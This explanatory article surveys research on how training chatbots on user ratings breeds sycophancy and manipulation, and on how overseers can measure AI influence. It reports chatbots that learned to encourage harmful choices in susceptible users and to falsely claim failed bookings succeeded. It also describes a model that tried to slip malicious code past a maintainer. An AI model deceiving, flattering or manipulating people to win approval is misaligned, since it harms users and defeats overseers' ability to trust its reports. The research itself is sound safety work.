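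In the other experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to drugs. Some of them approved when the chatbot encouraged them, and it learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to identify them from how they described themselves and gave everyone else proper advice.

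In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback when told about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

The therapy chatbot's bad advice would never show up in an average rating, because the 2% of users who got it were pleased with it and the other 98% got good advice. It didn't show up on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity either, where the version trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the model before training.

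However, the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find such people if they exist, but it doesn't show how many there are. It also used small models that are far behind today's. Two companies have since described what happened when they trained models on the reactions of real users.

### Hearts and thumbs

Han and colleagues at Meta built a model to predict which chatbot messages would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, all with one reward for helpfulness and another for safety, both based on experts' labels. The versions differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had in training. The team then tested them on real users.

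| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart when a conversation ends warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said it turn after turn to people who hadn't finished talking. Both versions trained on hearts were also more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

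Unwanted goodbyes are harmless and easy to spot. Even so, the team couldn't see the problem from the hearts, which went up. They found it by reading conversations and counting words, and they warn that this kind of inspection doesn't scale and can miss subtler changes in behaviour. A chatbot that had learned to leave out bad news would have been much harder to catch by searching for a word.

The flattering GPT‑4o update of April 2025 is the most prominent case in a released product. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.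 OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs ratings, so good ratings were expected and added little evidence that the model was better. The expert testers who had doubts were better placed to object, but some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions.

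The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the old version on Monday. User feedback was among the signals the company watched over the weekend, and it thanked those who had spoken up. People can recognise flattery this crude and will complain about it, even when the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings look fine.

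OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' judgement and users' long-term satisfaction. It hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effect of the other changes to the model, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

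### Don't experts, principles and AI judges correct for this?

One objection is that developers rarely train on users' ratings alone. OpenAI's reward signals also cover whether answers are correct, safe and in line with the company's written rules. If developers combine a sound signal with a biased one, the bias may not matter.

In the worked example, suppose experts recognize the flattery and rate the flattering answer at its real worth, 0.3 below the honest one, while users rate it 0.4 above. If users' ratings get a weight of w and experts' ratings get 1 − w, the flattering answer leads by 0.7w − 0.3. Training will discourage flattery when this lead is negative, which happens when users have less than about 43% of the weight. This fits OpenAI's account, in which a sound main signal kept flattery in check until other changes diluted it.

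But suppose flattery sways the experts half as much as it sways users. It then adds 0.35 to the experts' ratings, which puts the flattering answer 0.05 ahead with them too, so it wins however the two groups' ratings are weighted. Whether experts, principles or AI judges can correct for flattery depends on how far they share the users' blind spots.

Meta's hearts test partly answers the question for experts. Even in the most extreme version, rewards based on experts' labels had most of the weight, yet helpfulness fell and goodbyes quadrupled. One reason may be that each reward was applied to its own set of prompts, so the answers rewarded for predicted hearts weren't also scored using the experts' labels. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. This should stop the chatbot from saying goodbye mid-conversation, but it would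 do less to prevent influence that experts also mistake for help.

Written principles haven't been a reliable safeguard either. OpenAI's rules explicitly discouraged sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT‑4o, but no test in the release process measured it. Sharma and colleagues examined a reward model trained in Anthropic's style to be helpful, honest and harmless. On a set of invented prompts, it did not consistently discourage answers that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and it sometimes scored the answers with more potential to do so higher.

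AI judges look more promising, because an answer that flatters the user doesn't flatter the judge. Shapira and colleagues regard their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or from other models. But some AI judges can be misled about their own choices. Wu asked fifteen language models to choose between two answers and give a reason, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other answer. Nine models almost never accepted this false claim, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some models relied on their written reason to reject the claim. When Wu asked for only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

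Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly reminded the models of their choice but said the other answer was much better and they should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median model switched 91% of the time. Wu had offered no argument for switching, though switching isn't always a mistake, especially on a close call. Today's leading models are much stronger than the ones in this test and may switch less often. A judge that reads finished answers also faces no such pressure unless the answers themselves contain it.

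In 2024, Williams and colleagues tried using a second AI model to remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. In one version, the second model followed a list of principles. The filter helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the therapy chatbot from encouraging harm. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which made the chatbot look safer than it was.

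A more targeted remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the worked example, that penalty would be 0.4, equal to the flattering answer's lead, and flattering answers would stay at 1%. They proved the result mathematically but didn't train a model with the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

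The penalty needs a detector that can tell when an answer agrees with the user, which is hard when the user's opinion is only implied or the agreement lies in what the answer emphasises. A model trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. And because the detector looks only for agreement, it misses other kinds of influence, so a chatbot gets no penalty for leaving the main risk out of its advice to somebody who had no opinion.

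## Do surveys that ask users to reflect, or ask them later, do better?

Developers can try to collect better ratings instead of correcting a skewed reward. They can ask questions that take more thought than a thumbs-up, or wait to ask until users know more about the advice and its results.

### What surveys add to clicks

Social media companies have tried such surveys for years. They rank posts mainly by how likely people are to click, comment or keep watching, and people often do these things with posts they say they dislike. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the user's time. A platform surveys a small random sample of users, trains a model to predict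 how everyone else would answer, and uses the predictions to help rank posts.

Because the platform picks the sample at random, survey answers depend less on which users like to click buttons. They can also correct what a company infers from behaviour. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking users how well a video matched their interests. Judged by those answers, the company's earlier methods were right only 48.3% of the time when they identified an interest. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

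But surveys have their own weaknesses. One platform told the workshop that its predictions of users' survey answers typically correlated at only about 0.2 with the actual answers. Wording matters a great deal, since people answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" quite differently. On five-point scales, they almost always choose 4 or 5.

Questions about the whole platform are even less useful. When Facebook overhauled its ranking in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by just 0.5%. Narrow questions, such as whether someone has bullied the user in the past week, do better. A chatbot developer could ask users whether the chatbot had pressed them to decide quickly. But users may not know when a chatbot has left something out, whereas people generally know when someone has bullied them.

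### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm chose for people with what those people said they wanted. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the ten posts the algorithm would have shown first and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about each post, in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

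The algorithm's posts were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than the newest posts, and reading them made people feel worse about those opponents. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts less than the newest political posts, by 0.18 standard deviations. The survey therefore revealed a dissatisfaction that their engagement had not shown.

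The researchers built a third timeline for each person, using the ten posts that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection. However, almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's selection, and there were fewer posts by the other side. The researchers found no significant difference between the two timelines in how people felt about their opponents after reading.

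People evidently don't mind hostility when they agree with it, so asking them what they want won't remove it. The experiment had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts by choosing the less hostile one, hostility towards opponents fell sharply. But they based that rule on their own judgment that hostility was bad, rather than on the users' answers.

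### Giving people time to think

A quick survey may still record a first reaction. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people often have no preference in a new situation until they form one by thinking about it. It therefore proposes that a language model lead users through a dialogue about how they want an AI to behave, and that developers train on the result.

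*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) offers some evidence that helping users reflect works. After an interview about what they wanted to see, 48% of participants preferred the feed built from their answers, 29% preferred the baseline feed and 23% had no preference. Participants who used a structured manual method instead were almost evenly split.

The interview helped people get a feed they liked, but that doesn't show it helped them notice influence. Guided interviews did help people catch swapped photographs in a choice-blindness experiment, but those people had an earlier choice to remember. And if people form their preferences during a dialogue, the model leading it could shape those preferences.

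Simply asking users again later has a different problem, because their ratings can change for reasons other than regret. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. So if a third of users changed their minds about an answer, a developer couldn't conclude that they regretted their first rating without knowing how much ratings of harmless answers change over the same period.

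### Judging advice by how it turned out

Later ratings are more informative if users have learned something in the meantime. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on this idea, called hindsight simulation. Users who rate advice as soon as they get it have to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. If they see the outcome before rating, the chatbot gains nothing by making the outcome sound better than it will be.

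Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution. An 8K set is worth 1 to her, any other set −1, and buying nothing 0. The shop has no 8K sets, but its chatbot says it does, and she is 95% sure this is true. She expects the purchase to be worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1), or 0.9, so she is happier with the lie than she would be with an honest answer. Once she plugs in the television and sees that it isn't 8K, its value to her is −1, which is worse than the 0 she would have had if the chatbot had been honest.

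Developers can't make thousands of raters buy televisions, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences:

1. A chatbot that could see the features of three products answered questions from a simulated customer who couldn't.
2. The customer bought one of the products or none.
3. For hindsight feedback, another model worked out what happened next, such as whether the product had the feature the customer wanted. For immediate feedback, the researchers skipped this step.
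4. A simulated evaluator compared two such interactions and chose the better service.
5. The researchers trained the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons.

They measured true benefit as in the television example, except that a customer who overpaid for a suitable product scored less than 1. Someone who paid $1,500 when a suitable set cost $1,000 would score 1,000/1,500, or 0.67.

In one version, training on immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true benefit was −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the true benefit to 0.18. The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. The benefit was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated them.

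Simulated evaluators might behave differently from people, so Liang and colleagues also tested the trained chatbots with 200 human participants in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements, and buyers could then return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
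| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome. A company that surveyed customers at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

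The results depend on a task in which each customer has a fixed requirement and a product either meets it or doesn't. Even in this task, participants who bought nothing received no new information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would never have found out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture consequences that unfold over many steps.

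Many kinds of influence have no visible consequences for users to learn from. If a chatbot makes a user more favourable to a congestion charge, for example, nothing in her life will visibly go wrong as a result. A simulation could show her how the charge affects traffic, but not that the chatbot had left out the best argument against it.

When something goes wrong, people must also connect it to the AI. Sharma and colleagues, who searched real conversations for signs of harm, counted regret only if the user linked it to the AI's influence, for example by recognising that they had deferred to its judgment. This is a sensible way to avoid blaming the AI for every bad decision, but it excludes users who follow a chatbot's advice, regret it and blame only themselves.

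### Telling people what the AI was trying to do

An overseer can also tell users what the conversation concealed. After the bookshop experiment, for instance, some readers gave up their book once they learned which titles were sponsored. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from before and after such a disclosure in an experiment with 488 Americans.

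Participants asked an AI for advice on a topic they were fairly unsure about. The AI had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as taking big risks with their money. Of the participants, 238 used an interface called DISARM, which interrupted after the AI's third reply to warn that the AI could be manipulative. It also labelled manipulative replies and let users click on a reply to see the tactic and hidden incentive behind it. The other 250 used the same AI without DISARM.

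After seven to ten messages, participants rated the belief the AI had been promoting, then rated the AI and its advice. The researchers also asked participants what they thought the AI had been trying to achieve, but don't report how many guessed correctly. The researchers then told everyone that the AI had instructions to manipulate them, revealed its hidden incentive, and asked for new ratings of the advice.

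People moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, or 78% less. The table shows how each group rated the advice on a scale of 1 to 7, before and after the reveal.

| Rating of the advice | Without DISARM: before | Without DISARM: after | With DISARM: before | With DISARM: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
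| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Plan to act on it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

Before the reveal, the ratings from people without DISARM would have given an overseer little reason for alarm. After these people learned that the AI had been working against them, their ratings for bias rose by about a point, and their ratings on every other measure fell by less than a point. They still rated its advice slightly above the midpoint for helpfulness.

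By then both groups knew about the hidden incentive, yet people without DISARM still rated the advice more favourably. They may have stuck close to the ratings they had just given, or DISARM may have taught the other group more by pointing to particular sentences. Either way, people rate advice differently when they learn about the incentive late than when they know from the start.

The researchers didn't ask people to rate the harmful belief again after the reveal, so we don't know whether it faded. They also didn't include an honest adviser for comparison. People who have just heard that an AI manipulated them may feel they ought to lower its rating, and they might do the same to a harmless chatbot if they heard the same about it. To use re-rating as a test for manipulation, an overseer would need to know how far ratings fall when the accusation is false.

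The overseer also needs accurate information to disclose. DISARM took its labels from the plan that the researchers had told the AI to write for each reply. When the researchers had another language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, it agreed with human judges barely more often than chance, and the two human judges agreed only moderately with each other. If a model has learned to flatter people from its training, the overseer may have no secret instruction to reveal.

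In the group with DISARM, only 4.6% of messages confronted the AI about its motives, and 40.5% contained no resistance of any kind, although some of these came before the warning. An overseer reading the transcripts would have found few complaints, even though the group had largely resisted the influence.

### When the AI has changed the person who judges it

Re-rating assumes that the AI hasn't changed the standards by which the person judges it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which it has. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it can satisfy her more easily by soothing her worries than by nagging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food without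 guilt and is sincerely pleased with the assistant, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

A person whose values have changed judges the change by their new values, which we can call the problem of endorsement. Telling Alice exactly what the assistant did may not help, because she may now think the change was good for her.

Carroll and colleagues model a person as having a state that can change, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action by the AI can get a different score in each state. In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores each round of conspiracy content at −100, but one round turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. The total for three rounds depends on which preferences count:

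| Preferences that count | Scores for the three rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The ones Bob started with | −100, −100, −100 | −300 |
| The ones he holds at the start of each round | −100, +100, +100 | +100 |
| The ones he ends up with | +100, +100, +100 | +300 |

If leaving Bob alone scores 0, an AI trained on his current or final preferences should convert him. Carroll and colleagues compare training on current preferences to training recommendation systems on clicks. They compare training on final preferences to ordinary RLHF, in which a rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

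Counting only initial preferences protects Bob but goes wrong in other cases. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, an AI following this rule would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Asking him again periodically might not help, because he would keep asking for more of the same. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI serving his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

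Another option is to use the preferences the person would have had without the AI. This fits the definition of influence as Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe those preferences. An AI tutor or therapist would also get no credit for helping someone develop better values than they would have reached alone.

Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing only actions that every possible version of the person would judge at least as good as having no AI. That rules out converting Bob, but it may leave the AI with no permitted actions. They compare eight such standards, and each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical.

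### Is informed approval enough?

Some people would say that Alice's approval should settle the matter, provided she knows what the assistant did and has thought it over. She is an adult, it is her health, and it isn't obvious that her earlier preferences should bind her for life. People often come to value things they once disliked, through education, friendship or therapy, and we usually let them judge whether the change was good. An overseer who overrules Alice has to rely on someone else's idea of how she should live, which is paternalism. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) formalizes this view by requiring, among other things, that people still support the course of events when they look back on it with their final preferences.

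The opposing view is that people's approval of a change in their values can't show whether the change came about legitimately. If an AI can change what people value, successful manipulation will leave them approving of it, just as good teaching would. In Bob's case, the conversion gets its highest score when it is judged in retrospect by his final preferences. Carroll and colleagues add that the same numbers can describe a change most people would welcome, so the scores can't be used to determine which kind of change took place.

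*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that after people shared an emotional experience with an AI, they rated AI as more supportive than they had expected, whether or not they had wanted to talk to one. When asked whom they would choose next time, 70.1% chose an AI over a human stranger. They may have learned from experience that AI is good at this, or the conversation may have given them a taste for a kind of support that isn't good for them, and asking how satisfied they are can't distinguish between the two.

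The value of approval as evidence depends partly on how often fairly influenced and manipulated people each approve, which researchers could measure. Suppose an AI influences 100 people fairly and manipulates another 100, and 90 in each group approve. An overseer can't tell from approval which group a person is in. If the overseer then tells everyone what the AI did, approval might fall to 45 in the manipulated group but stay at 90 in the other. Two-thirds of the 135 people who still approve were influenced fairly, while about 85% of the 65 who object (55 people) were manipulated. In this example, objecting after disclosure is stronger evidence of manipulation than approving is of fair influence. But fewer people will object if the AI is better at changing their values.

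The two positions also conflict less than they seem to, because the charge of paternalism is about how to treat Alice now, while the concern about certification is about what to conclude about the assistant. Her assistant can order the fast food she asks for, and its developer can still decline to reward it for having talked her out of her worries.

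## What can be measured without relying on users to notice?

Alice doesn't know what she would have wanted without her assistant. But an overseer could give the assistant to a thousand randomly chosen people and withhold it from a thousand others. The second group would show roughly what the first would have been like, on average, without the assistant, and nobody in either group would have to notice anything.

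Overseers can also read the conversations, which shows what a system does, and test the raters, which shows what they reward. Both methods are usually cheaper, but neither shows how much the system has changed anyone's views.

### Comparing randomly chosen groups

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a new version of a chatbot makes people more favourable to a congestion charge.

1. Before collecting any data, the overseer writes down which attitudes and behaviours to measure, such as support for the charge on a 0–100 scale and whether people sign a petition about it.
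2. Everyone answers the attitude questions.
3. The overseer randomly assigns each person to the new version, the old version or no chatbot.
4. When the trial period ends, everyone answers the same questions again and can sign the petition.
5. The overseer compares the groups.

If average support ends at 58 with the new version, 53 with the old one and 52 with no chatbot, the new version raised support by 6 points, 5 more than the old one did. Because news about the charge would affect all three groups alike, it wouldn't change these differences. Participants only have to say what they think now, so the method works even if all of them would sincerely deny that the chatbot had affected them.

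The comparison group is essential. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that 86% of participants in one study followed Claude's advice, while only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a part in their decision. Some of the 86% might have made the same choice without any advice, so that figure alone doesn't measure influence.

Researchers also need to measure a system's effect on people separately from what people say about the system. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real conflicts with an AI. A label warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust the AI less and see it as less objective. But the label didn't reliably reduce the AI's effect on how right they felt or on their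 willingness to repair the conflict, so a developer who tracked only trust would have thought the label was protecting people.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used random assignment in a study of 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions. They then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so that simply having a chat couldn't explain the difference. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

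The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
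| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional canvassers by about 7p. People also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so the more influential partner would also have scored higher in a satisfaction survey.

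Participants' reports were also a poor guide to the accuracy of what they were told. The researchers ran the persuaders' messages through an automated fact-checker and found that the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

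Participants in any such experiment may report a change of mind to please the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Most of the AI's effect had gone, but politeness can't easily explain the part that lasted for months.

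### How many people does it take?

The averages of two random groups always differ a little by chance, so small effects need large groups. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For two equal groups, this gives

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Because d is squared, an effect a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many people.

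Measuring attitudes before the conversation as well as after it reduces the number of people a study needs. Most of the variation in what people think after a conversation existed before it, and researchers can adjust for that part. If the two measurements have a correlation of r, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, the study needs 36% as many people.

The first and last rows of this table use the two effects that Kalla and colleagues found in their eight-week experiment.

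| Effect (d) | People per group | With a before-measure (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (one openly persuasive conversation) | about 120 | about 44 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 | about 570 |
| 0.034 (eight weeks of covert argument) | about 13,600 | about 4,900 |

That experiment had 3,160 people in three groups. If the groups were equal and the before-measure was this good, it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034. Its result is therefore better evidence that the effect was small than that there was an effect. Small experiments can reliably detect only large effects. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied financial and emotional decisions with 233 people. Without a before-measure, the smallest effect a study of that size can reliably detect is about 0.37, even if it has two equal groups.

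Small effects matter when a system has many users, but a study of 300 people would almost certainly miss a shift of one person in a hundred. The developer could then truthfully report that it had found no significant effect. The study would be more informative if the developer decided in advance what size of effect would matter, recruited enough people to detect it, and published the largest effect the results couldn't rule out.

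This needn't be expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, two groups of 4,900 people taking 20 minutes each would cost about £39,000, roughly a tenth of the cost of the typical preference-label contract Lambert describes. An eight-week trial would cost far more per person, but developers already randomly assign users to different versions, as Meta does in its seven-day trials, and could add a few attitude questions to those tests.

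### Reading the transcripts

In a transcript audit, outside reviewers or an AI classifier search conversations for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false deadlines or invented facts. To use a classifier, auditors define the tactics, have people label a sample of conversations, and check that the classifier mostly matches their labels. The classifier can then read far more conversations than people could. Sharma and colleagues screened 1.5 million conversations this way and found patterns too rare to show up in averages.

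An audit can't show whether a tactic worked, because the effect of an argument depends on who is reading it, what they already thought and the context. Anna Gausen of the UK's AI Security Institute explains this in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*.

Google DeepMind measured both tactics and effects in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read one-sided information on cards. The others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one option. The model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics with half of these people and not to deceive the other half.

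An AI judge looked for eight tactics in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's messages when the model had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it hadn't. Yet the model was about equally effective at changing people's views of the policies in both cases. In the conversations about investments and supplements, the model told to manipulate changed beliefs more on one measure for each topic, but the judge didn't score those conversations.

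People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear after people had already resisted its position.

The cards were one-sided, so the experiment measured how much more a conversation moved people than biased reading did, which may understate the model's full influence. On supplements, the version of the model told not to deceive strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards did. Participants also rated the model as less helpful and less enjoyable on supplements, where it had the least influence, than on the other subjects, so an overseer who investigated only the subject with the lowest ratings would have missed those where the model had more influence.

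Counting tactics can also miss what persuades people. In the debating experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. An auditor looking for guilt trips would see nothing wrong with a long, informative answer. But an auditor can check whether the claims are true, which participants evidently could not do.

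In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used a language model to help identify persuasive strategies from the conversations themselves. This partly addresses the limits of fixed lists, because it could reveal tactics that nobody had thought to look for.

Audits for manipulative tactics are worth doing even when the tactics fail. DeepMind's researchers count an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, and a developer can correct the behaviour without first finding out who was fooled.

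### Checking the raters

Developers can also find out how far their raters' judgments depend on things that shouldn't matter, without asking the raters about it.

**Repeated items** measure random error but not a steady bias. The developer shows a rater the same pair twice, some time apart. If raters have fixed preferences and record the wrong one with probability e, their two answers match with probability (1 − e)² + e². In the small experiment that repeated comparisons after three days, 68% of answers matched, which would mean an error rate of 20%.

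**Reversing the order** of the answers measures the effect of position, such as the one that led shoppers to favor the rightmost stockings. Half the raters see answer A first and half see it second. If A wins 65% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second, the average of 60% is a fair estimate of how much raters prefer A, and going first adds about 5 points to that.

**Matched pairs** measure how much a single feature sways raters. The developer makes one change to an answer, such as adding a compliment to the user or replacing "probably" with "certainly", and raters compare the two versions. If raters were indifferent to compliments, each version would win half the time. If the flattering version wins 60% of the time, the compliment alone adds about 0.4 on the reward model's scale. About 200 independent comparisons are enough to distinguish 60% from 50% reliably, far fewer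 than are needed to detect small shifts in opinion.

Matched pairs can also reveal a halo effect. If raters score the flattering version as more accurate, they must be wrong, because both versions make the same claims. Testing the effect of confident wording takes more care, because "certainly" is the better word when the evidence is strong. The clearest test uses false claims, for which no confidence is justified.

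Raters may reasonably enjoy a compliment, so preferring an answer that includes one doesn't prove they were misled. Real flattery is also rarely this easy to separate from the rest of an answer. A model that praises a business plan will usually leave out some of the plan's risks, and a developer would need a separate set of answer pairs to test whether raters notice the omission.

### Who measures influence now

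Google included results from its manipulation tests in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The largest body of work comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its Human Influence team has run dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants in two years, according to the institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). Three of the team's experiments compared 19 models on more than 700 political issues.

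University researchers have compared models from different companies. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. In their first experiment, a conversation with a model raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The results depended on the instructions as well as the model. Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information cut its effect from 17 points to 13, while the same instruction slightly increased the effect of the other three models. Testing a model with one set of instructions is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive it will be in a product that gives it different instructions.

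Other tests measure whether a model will try to persuade people. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for things such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost always refused on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

Most of these experiments give a model a side to argue for, so they measure how persuasive it can be more than how an ordinary assistant affects people who ask it for help. A few experiments include unmodified chatbots, which is closer to ordinary use, and developers could test their own products the same way.

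Ratings and user trials also leave out people who aren't users. The AI Security Institute describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer had no way to rate the model, so only someone watching the model's actions could have caught this.

### What an experiment costs and what it leaves open

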